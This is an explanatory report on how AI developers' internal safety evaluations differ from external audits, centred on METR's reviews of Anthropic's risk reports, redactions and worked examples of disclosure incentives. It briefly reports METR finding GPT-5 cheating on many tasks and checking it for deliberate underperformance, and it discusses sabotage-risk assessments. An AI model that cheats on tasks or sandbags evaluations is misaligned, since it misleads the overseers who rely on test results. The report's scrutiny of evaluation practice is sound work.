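# Internal AI safety evaluations and external audits: who knows what, and when developers share it

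## The parties, the tests and the information gap

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a user make a biological weapon, or tends to behave in ways its developers did not intend, such as deceiving the people it works for. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, run these tests on their own models and publish some of the results. Outside organisations test the same models with whatever access the companies grant. Each company has the model, the training records, the test logs and the staff who ran the tests, while everyone else relies on what the company publishes, what they can learn by using the product and, in a few cases, what the company shows them in confidence.

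### Who relies on the evidence

The developer, the company that trains the model, must decide whether to keep training it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it and with which safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer", the staff member who oversees the company's safety policy, make the final decision under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR or Apollo Research, decide which tests to spend their limited time on and which conclusions to endorse publicly.

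Government institutes do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, credits the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Policymakers have to decide which companies to regulate and what to make them disclose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, recommended a "trust but verify" approach because it found gaps in the information available on safety practices and pre-release testing, among other things.

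Customers choose whether to build on a model and for which tasks, and a court may later find that choice negligent. Investors weigh the chance of a costly incident. Insurers have to price that risk, and Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude AI harms altogether because the risks are new and poorly understood. Members of the public decide whether to use AI systems and what to ask of their legislators, and they bear the harm from a bad release even if they don't use the system.

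These people do not all need the same evidence. A hospital that buys a model needs to know how it behaves in a hospital. A legislator may care more about a model that the company uses only for its own research.

### The tests and the documents

An internal evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that the developer designs, runs and scores itself. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, for example, Anthropic tested the model's abilities in chemical and biological weapons and in automated AI research, and assessed the risk that it would act against its operators' intentions in high-stakes work.

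In a third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the developer does the testing or reviewing, as METR did for OpenAI's GPT-5 before its 2025 release. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used an AI system to read through GPT-5's reasoning, concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of it cheating on tasks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, holds that such assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration pointed out in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) that outsiders can also check a company's internal assessments, if the company shares them.

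An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. For example, Anthropic has committed to commissioning a review, about once a year, of whether it kept the main procedural promises in its policy, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reviewer compares Anthropic's conduct with the written policy and does not need to run a model. Anthropic limits this review to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes", so a clean result would not show whether the models are dangerous.

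People in the field use the word "audit" more loosely than this. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) counted model tests as one of five kinds of audit. Brundage and colleagues ask for much more, including deep access to non-public information. They wrote that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist as of December 2025, although they class METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels.

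Most of the public evidence comes from two kinds of company document. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards, as Anthropic did in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. In a risk report, which is issued periodically, a developer argues how much risk its models pose with their safeguards in place. Anthropic's risk reports cover every model it has on the market and any internal model it judges significantly riskier than those it has already reported on. In the sabotage chapter of its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic set out its case as numbered claims, starting with what experience of earlier models would lead one to expect. Anthropic redacts some material before publishing these reports. It said the text it withheld from its report on Claude Mythos Preview would either help people misuse the model or expose commercial secrets. Employees and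 some outside reviewers get a fuller version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the governance research group GovAI welcomed the added transparency and noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

### What the developer knows

The obvious part of the information gap is test scores that never appear in a system card. Brundage and colleagues add that even for published scores, readers can rarely learn the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or left out bad findings.

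Some models never reach the public. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff already used heavily. It told Axios that it trains and tests many exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

The developer also knows how much elicitation went into a test, meaning how hard its staff tried to get the model to show its full ability. A model that fails a task at first may pass with better instructions, more attempts or software tools. Only the developer can check whether the test questions were in the training data. If they were, a high score may show memory rather than skill.

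Incidents are another part of the information gap. Anthropic runs automatic filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported the company's August 2026 disclosure that the filters had not covered those chats for eleven months up to April. Nobody outside the company could have found this by using the public product.

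Finally, the developer knows which tests its staff never ran. If a system card does not mention a danger, readers cannot tell whether the test for it went badly or was never run.

### Three different gaps

It is tempting to treat all of this as one problem, secrecy, with one cure, disclosure. That works for only part of the list.

Unpublished scores, unreleased models and known incidents are private information because the developer knows about them and outsiders who must make decisions based on them do not. The developer could close this gap immediately by publishing what it already knows. Economists associate this situation with adverse selection, in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad pay the same for both, so the better products, which cost more to make, lose out. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger in AI, where careful developers pay for safety work and less careful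 ones can make similar claims for less money.

Elicitation effort is a hidden action because outsiders cannot observe it. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard, in which people have a reason to make less effort when nobody can see it. The developer knows how hard its staff tried, but not what they would have found by trying harder. Staff can also go easy without being told to. Apollo Research suggested that internal auditors may be lenient simply because they do not want colleagues to think they are slowing things down.

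When nobody has run a test, the developer knows no more about the result than the public does, and complete access to the company's files would not help. Something close to this happened when METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with the company's conclusion about the risk but found the evidence for it inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR judged that the survey revealed little about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR could see the survey, but it needed a better measurement, which nobody had made.

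A single event can move between these categories. While a filter is off and no one has checked, neither the company nor its customers know. Once an engineer notices, the company has private information until it publishes the finding.

Requiring disclosure could also weaken internal testing. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) cites a warning from BSA, a software trade association, that if governments forced companies to publish their internal assessments, the companies would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. BSA's members have an obvious interest in making this argument, but if it is right, a disclosure rule would reduce the amount of information there is to disclose.

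### One low score, several readings

For example, suppose a developer gives a new model 100 hacking tasks and considers a model dangerous if it scores 50 or more. The system card reports a score of 12. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 models like this one are dangerous. A thorough test would give 18 of those 20 a score of 50 or more, and would give the other 2 and all 80 safe models a score below 50.

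If the developer tested thoroughly and would have published any result, the card lowers the chance that this model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. Out of 100 such models, 82 would score low (80 safe ones and 2 dangerous ones that the tests missed), and 2 in 82 is about 2%.

Suppose the thorough test gave 61, but the developer published the 12 from an earlier, cruder run. The developer knows its model is dangerous, while a reader who trusts the score still puts the chance of that at 2%. A reader who suspects the developer would always find some low score to publish should ignore the 12 and stay at 20%. The 61 is private information, but anyone with access to the test logs would find it.

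Suppose instead that 12 is the only score, but the staff allowed one attempt per task and no software tools, and that a test this weak catches only 6 of the 20 dangerous models. Then 94 models in 100 would score low, and 14 of those (about 15%) would be dangerous. An outsider who demanded every result on file would receive the same 12. Someone has to repeat the test with more effort to uncover the hidden action, or watch the staff at work, as an embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company) might.

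Alternatively, the staff may have worked hard and published everything, but each of the 100 tasks takes a few minutes and the real danger lies in attacks that take days. The score then has no bearing on the question, so the right figure is still 20% for both the company and the reader, and only a new test could improve on it. The company's own managers may sincerely believe the figure is 2%.

The printed number is the same in all four versions.

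### Claims that can be checked

Which version a reader should believe depends partly on what else the developer states and whether anyone can check it. If the developer says the model scored 12 on specific tasks, with specific instructions and one attempt at each, an outsider who has the tasks and access to the model can test the claim by running the tasks again. The outsider has to take it on trust when the developer says it "made every effort to bring out the model's abilities".

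A developer with a dangerous model can make the same claim about its testing effort as a developer with a safe one, so the claim alone gives no reason to think the model is either. Readers have to rely on the company's reputation and on what it would lose if the truth came out later. When a claim can be checked, however, a company that makes a false one risks exposure, and its alternative is to say nothing. Economists use the term verifiable disclosure for a statement that its maker can withhold but cannot falsify without detection. Readers no longer need to ask whether such a statement is true, and can ask why the company didn't say more. Under some conditions, they come to treat silence as bad news and almost every company ends up disclosing, a process known as unravelling.

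A claim can mislead even if outsiders can check it. In the version of the story where the developer withheld the 61, the published 12 was true, and an outsider who repeated the crude test would have got 12 again.

Many statements fall between the two types. During the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI filled in what METR called an "assurance checklist", and METR reported that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR was relying on attestation, a developer's formal statement that a fact is true, which an evaluator may cite without seeing the proof. An attestation does not let anyone check the fact at the time, but it records a specific claim that the company can be held to if it turns out to be wrong. The origin of evidence also matters. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the company provided existing internal documents, including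 an internal team's draft critique of the report, as well as written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. Staff who write a memo for their own use, before any reviewer has asked a question, have less opportunity to shape it to the reviewer's concerns than staff who answer in an interview.

Claims that nothing is missing are the hardest to check. Brundage and colleagues call this the "completeness problem". An auditor who wants high confidence has to establish that the company has brought forward every relevant model, training run and process. The auditor can confirm a score by repeating the test, but no single test can rule out the existence of other scores. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier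 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). To verify that these models were the most capable, an outsider would need to know what other models each company had.

Readers of the public documents know even less. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) credited Anthropic with revealing a good deal in August 2026 that it had no duty to reveal, some of it alarming. He found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring overall, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

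## How far private and public accounts differ in documented cases

Anthropic's account in one chapter of the August report, on automated research, can be compared with an outside one. Anthropic gave METR the private version, and on November 5, 2026, METR used it to publish a review of the chapter and a longer assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's private evidence with its public statements, and most of the cases on record involve METR and Anthropic.

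### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its risk report on August 14. The report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models scored so high on its best task-based tests that a further gain in ability would barely show. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that claim the same day, along with the company's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software.

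Anthropic was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two wordings. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence would have been equally true if the estimate had been 1.5, so readers could not tell from it that the company's estimate was close to the threshold, or that its staff thought they might already have exceeded it.

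METR also analyzed the private numbers itself. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

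The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic has tied plans to reaching 2. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes 2 as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. People who read "not yet" in August could conclude that those measures were not due, whereas "about 2, possibly more" would have given them reason to ask how far along the measures were.

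In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike the company, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has a fair defence of its sentence. It was true on the company's central estimate, which was slightly under 2 and which the company believed was more likely too high than too low, so "no" was a reasonable answer to a yes-or-no question. But a risk report can give more than a yes or no, and Anthropic's staff had already written the fuller answer in the private version. METR's comparison does not establish why that answer was not made public.

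Anthropic has since changed its public position. Rodriguez reports that the company stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had now crossed its own line, citing both the current pace and what it expects of its next models. That leaves open whether the July models had crossed it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the longer of the two documents, is based on eleven weeks of work, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees.

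The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of the data. METR had benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks, and historical figures on Anthropic's training efficiency, training compute and headcount, including which staff had contributed to which advances. It also saw code output, spending on AI agents, each team's estimates of how much AI helped, and internal documents on research that AI had done without close supervision. The two employees whom METR considered best informed about measuring the speed-up often met with METR's staff.

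The interviews kept to a scope fixed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to provide information in a few cases. Bot Mutiny notes that, midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa points out. It read Anthropic's recorded scores and did not rerun the tests. Reading the scores closed much of the gap in private information but less of the gap in hidden action. METR did see how much Anthropic had spent on running models through the sample tasks, which is some evidence of the effort behind a score, though weaker evidence than rerunning the test.

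### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The claim covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the team reached this conclusion.

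The most publicly visible part of the case is a chart of benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. METR estimated that AECI scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the estimate of 1.9. That interval covers only error in each model's score, not uncertainty about which models to include or how to scale task difficulty. When METR varied the assumption about difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez stresses that almost every version METR tried still came out around 2, so the extremes of the wider range should carry less weight than its middle. Even so, quoting the narrower interval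 as the full uncertainty overstates what METR knows.

This estimate relied substantially on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that METR knew by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR dated each model by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that the timeline could include both released and unreleased models.

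Three extra data points matter so much because one new model isn't enough to show whether the pace of progress has changed. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year, and a new model scores 9 points above the old trend. The pace may have increased to 19 points a year, or an unusually large training run may have produced a one-time gain, after which the old pace will resume. Scores from later models can distinguish the two, because they will rise by 19 points a year if the pace has changed and by 10 if it has not.

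People outside the company saw a large jump with the Claude Mythos model but little of the models that followed. thezvi thinks the public models alone could validly be read as showing a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that the internal models rule this out, and notes that they raised the estimate from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9. Brinsa describes METR's position more cautiously, saying the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

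The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks a one-time jump is the better explanation. He points out that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, he finds that the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that was not redacted. He may well be right, since METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the estimate more seriously. But his reply relies on evidence that Ord cannot examine.

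The acceleration was also lower, at 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, or because its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models, so the scores understate Anthropic's progress. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli ended up convinced.

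### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called that judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure.

Some of the evidence for AI's share came from informal Slack polls of employees. They estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster still has to wait for it to run, and the experiment may fail.

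If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. The ends of METR's range give about 1.2 and 2.6. This matters for the dispute about August because Anthropic was then comparing its research with how fast it would have gone without AI, whereas METR's "twice as fast" compares October's total pace with the past. The November headline therefore does not by itself contradict the August sentence. The private report, where Anthropic had already written that it might be over the line, gives stronger support to METR's criticism of that sentence.

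### The redactions

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. At the top of its assessment, METR wrote that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

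A published table lists what METR could and could not discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also redacted METR's detailed description of the data it had seen, so only a summary of that description is public.

Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended them in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he thought that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and give other developers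 "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a tradeoff and said the company was still weighing it.

The safety half of this argument is strongest for technical detail. A company that learns which training methods worked, or which shortage a rival has overcome, knows where to invest. It is harder to see how a forecast of a future model's scores would help anyone build that model, although investors and competitors would want to see it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Because the same facts are often both dangerous to share and valuable to keep secret, outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a redaction.

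thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as the price of getting the report at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the unredacted version.

Publishing the hidden evidence would have let people check METR's honesty and look for explanations that its analysts had missed. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about it. The public has only one small team's interpretation, and METR itself thought that people had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of that team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the person's work.

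Redaction played a much smaller part in the four-company *Frontier Risk Report* earlier in the year. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

### What people outside can still check

Outsiders had some warning from public data. In July, a month before Anthropic's report, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR analyzed Anthropic's published figure that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as good as before, every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed with him, and even if he was right, a researcher's output can double without the company's models improving twice as fast.

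Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had read the public evidence quite differently. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, and after METR's report he said that he had been seriously wrong. Comparing the top of his range with Anthropic's private estimate for the summer, which was close to 2, gives a rough measure of the information gap between outside specialists and the company. Some of the difference may come from Greenblatt's own assumptions, since he could have given more weight to figures like the one Kwa used.

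The benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites records from OpenAI and Google in which people give AI messier research tasks, and the systems manage much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. He could not make the same comparison for Anthropic because it has not released similarly detailed data. METR accepts that the link between scores on well-specified tasks and broader ability is uncertain. Rodriguez adds that benchmarks could instead understate ability, since mathematics scores have not started rising much faster even as AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

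None of these checks covers the 80% attribution or METR's view that no serious bottleneck would stop progress in the next twelve months. For both, outsiders can rely only on METR's word and whatever Anthropic chooses to add. McCandlish promised a report with the company's own analysis of its speed.

### February 2026: a conclusion without enough support

The August chapter had a predecessor in February, when Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field was very low. METR objected to Anthropic's weak survey, and its original review pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI might speed up AI research substantially before it could automate it completely, which was the subject of the August dispute.

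METR wrote that, on the evidence in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report alone, it would likely have disagreed with the report's conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own evaluations had found Opus 4.6 incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its report did not give readers good reason to believe it.

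The failure in August was that Anthropic had a more informative answer than the one it published, whereas in February the argument itself was weak. METR proposed a larger survey with finer-grained answers, as well as other indicators that would give earlier warning.

Sometimes private and public texts differ mainly because the public one is out of date. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it read an unredacted copy of the February 11 version and then a revised version on March 3, and it published a review of each. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. Until that update came out, METR knew of corrections that the report's public readers did not. In the first such exercise, recorded in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its drafts both with and without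 redactions, so the reviewers could see every cut and judge whether it mattered.

### The filter that nobody knew was off

Comparing Anthropic's private and public accounts of its biological-weapons filters would have found no discrepancy. Contractor chats went unfiltered from around May 2025 to April 2026, but when Anthropic wrote its February 2026 report, its staff believed the protection was in place.

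A reviewer who read the private February report and interviewed the staff would have formed the same false belief, because the employees believed it too. Finding the error required testing the filter on those chats, for instance by sending a forbidden request through the same channel to see whether the filter blocked it.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment in August of the danger from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though it still put the risk no higher than "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls this change quiet and retroactive. The company could have kept the failure private, so its decision to publish is some evidence of candour, but it gives no information about failures the company has yet to notice.

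METR's review did not cover this part of the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within the company, can request an outside review of the whole report, but thezvi noted in August that it had not done so.

### Companies that let someone look

These cases are not enough to estimate the average gap across the industry, because nearly all of the detail comes from one developer, which invited the evaluator in. A company with something much worse to hide has a reason not to invite an evaluator, so the documented gaps may be smaller than is typical.

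There is also reason to suspect the opposite, because Anthropic and METR did not pick their subject at random. McCandlish said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and published figures for something that changes month by month are soon out of date. On a slower-moving question, such as whether a model can explain a known laboratory method, the private and public accounts might hardly differ.

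Extended access doesn't guarantee that an outside evaluator has seen enough. thezvi quotes METR acknowledging that its understanding of Anthropic's bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If the work had stopped in September, METR might have given the public a different answer, and neither METR nor its readers would have known that information was missing.

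## What a test result is worth to the developer, internal against external

A developer can use a test result to improve its own decisions, such as whether to launch a model now or fix it first, and to influence the decisions of customers, insurers and governments. An internal result is usually better for the developer's own decisions because its staff have fuller access to the model. An external result can still be worth more overall if the people the developer wants to convince will not take its word.

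### A result that only the developer sees

Economists define the value of information as how much it raises the expected payoff of the best decision someone can make. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the test showed, the result has no value in this sense.

Suppose a developer has finished a model, and one in ten models like it has a serious flaw. If the developer launches now, it gains 100 if the model is sound and loses 500 if it is flawed. If it fixes the model first, it gains 50 either way, because the work and delay use up half the gain.

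Without a test, launching is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average, so the developer should fix the model instead, which is worth 50. It should launch only if it thinks the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 12, where the two choices are worth the same.

Suppose the developer has an internal test that 90% of flawed models fail (its sensitivity) and 95% of sound models pass (its specificity). An outside evaluator, who has less access, offers a test with the same specificity but a sensitivity of 60%. The table shows the results of each test on 1,000 such models.

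| | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Flawed models that pass | 10 | 40 |
| Sound models that fail | 45 | 45 |
| Flawed models that fail | 90 | 60 |
| Average payoff (launch after a pass, fix after a fail) | 87.25 | 70.75 |
| Value of the result (average payoff minus 50) | 37.25 | 20.75 |

With the internal test, the developer launches 865 models. The 855 sound ones earn 100 each and the 10 flawed ones lose 500 each, for a total of 80,500. It fixes the other 135, which earn 50 each, or 6,750 in total. The average is 87.25 per model, which is 37.25 more than if the developer fixed every model.

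A perfect test would be worth 45, so the internal test provides most of that value. The external test is worth 16.5 less because an additional 30 flawed models pass it. Each one costs the developer 550, because the developer loses 500 instead of earning 50 by repairing the model.

### Why the developer's own word carries little weight

A customer starts out 90% confident that the model is sound, like everyone else, and will buy only if its confidence is at least 95%. If it believed the developer's report of an internal pass, its confidence would rise to 855 out of 865, or 98.8%, and it would buy. But the developer wants the sale whatever the test showed, so the customer expects it to report a pass either way. The customer therefore learns nothing from the report and stays at 90%.

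Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey information, depending on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests match.

Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. Customers want to rate it accurately, while the developer wants them to rate it 10 points too high and equally dislikes ratings above and below that target. Customers cannot trust an exact figure from the developer, because they know the developer would add 10 to it, and if they subtracted 10, the developer would add 20.

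The developer can, however, credibly say whether the model is above or below 30. Customers then rate the model at the midpoint of the range they are told, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". A developer whose model is at exactly 30 would like a rating of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no preference. With a worse model it would rather be rated 15, and with a better one 65, so it has no reason to lie. As the developer's preferred exaggeration grows, its credible statements become less informative, and once the exaggeration reaches 25 points they convey nothing.

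A company that wants every possible sale is well past that limit. The developer in the launch example may not be, because it loses 500 if it launches a flawed model. If a customer were sure of that loss, and sure that the developer had run its test, they could treat the launch itself as evidence of a pass. But the customer can't be sure of either, because the developer might expect most of the harm from a flaw to fall on other people, or might have skipped the test. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries.

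### What an external pass adds

The customer does believe the outside evaluator. An external pass raises the customer's confidence to 855 out of 895, or about 95.5%, which is just enough for it to buy.

Suppose the customer needs a model now, so the developer cannot win the contract later with a repaired version. The model passes the external test 89.5% of the time, so the external result is worth 20.75 plus 89.5% of the contract's value. The internal result is still worth 37.25. The two results are worth the same if the contract is worth about 18.4. With any larger contract, the external result is worth more, even though four times as many flawed models pass the external test. With a contract worth 40, the external result is worth about 56.6.

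But if the customer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the developer arranged the test so that any model would pass, a pass raises its confidence to only 94.9%, and the developer loses the sale. A developer that pays for an external test is therefore paying partly for the evaluator's independence.

External auditors vary in how independent they are of the developer. At the lower assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest level. Customers are still trusting the developer's word to the extent that the auditor relies on it.

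Even when the test is fully independent, some models that pass are flawed, here 40 of 895. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, as cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

### Credibility pays only under certain conditions

A developer does not always gain from credible tests. Suppose that, instead of facing a threshold, it earns 1 for every percentage point of the customer's confidence. Without a test it earns 90. With the external test, the customer's confidence rises to 95.5% after a pass and falls to 42.9% after a fail. A pass happens 89.5% of the time and a fail 10.5%, so the developer still earns 90 on average.

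The customer's confidence after the test must, on average, equal its confidence before the test. If the customer expected the test to raise its confidence, it would already have reason to be more confident. So when the developer's reward is proportional to that confidence, the gains after a pass and the losses after a fail cancel out on average.

This balance does not hold when the customer buys only at 95% or above. At 90% the customer does not buy, so failing the external test loses the developer no sales, while passing wins the contract. If the threshold were 85%, the customer would already be buying, and the external test could only lose the developer the contract, which would happen 10.5% of the time. A developer with trusting customers therefore has less reason to want an outside test than one whose customers hesitate.

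Credibility can also benefit the developer if it changes what the developer does. If the prospect of an outside test makes its staff more careful, so that only one model in twenty has a serious flaw, customers who know this will be 95% confident that a model has no such flaw before they see its test result. Their confidence is higher because the models are better.

These calculations assume that the customer hears about a fail as well as a pass. They also leave out the evaluator's fee and the staff time needed to support an outside test.

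### What it costs to know

A failed test in a company's files can make a launch more expensive if the launch goes wrong, because courts in the United States can award punitive damages against a company that knew about a serious danger and disregarded it. Under the definition above, information can never have negative value because someone who dislikes a result can ignore it, but a company may not be able to do so safely.

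Suppose most of the harm from a flaw falls on other people, so the developer earns 60 even from a flawed launch. It launches everything and earns 96 on average. It would launch even after a failed internal test, so the test is worth nothing to it. Now suppose a court would charge it 500 for launching a flawed model after a failed test. If it ran the test, it would then fix every model that failed and earn 92.85 on average, 3.15 less than without the test. The developer therefore has a reason not to run the test, even though testing would keep 90 of every 100 flawed models off the market. If the court charged 500 for every flawed launch, whether or not the developer had known of the flaw, the same test would be worth 37.85 to it.

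A company's own rules can also require it to act on a test result. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model at this level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. OpenAI responded by isolating the model more strictly inside the company and strengthening protections against harmful cyber actions. It also began monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, at what it called "significant compute cost".

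Such a policy is meant to work this way, but it makes a worrying result expensive for the company. The company has less room to put off that expense when an outside evaluator found the problem, because somebody else knows that the company knows about it.

### What outsiders have found that insiders missed

Developers have usually run their own tests by the time an outside evaluator arrives, so the value of the external test depends on what it adds to theirs. In the example, 10 flawed models in 1,000 pass the internal test. If the two tests miss flaws independently, 6 of those 10 fail the external test, but about 43 sound models also fail it and go for unnecessary repairs. In that case, adding the external test is worth only about 1.2 on balance. It would add nothing if it caught only flaws that the internal test also catches, and about 3.4 if it caught all 10 that the internal test missed.

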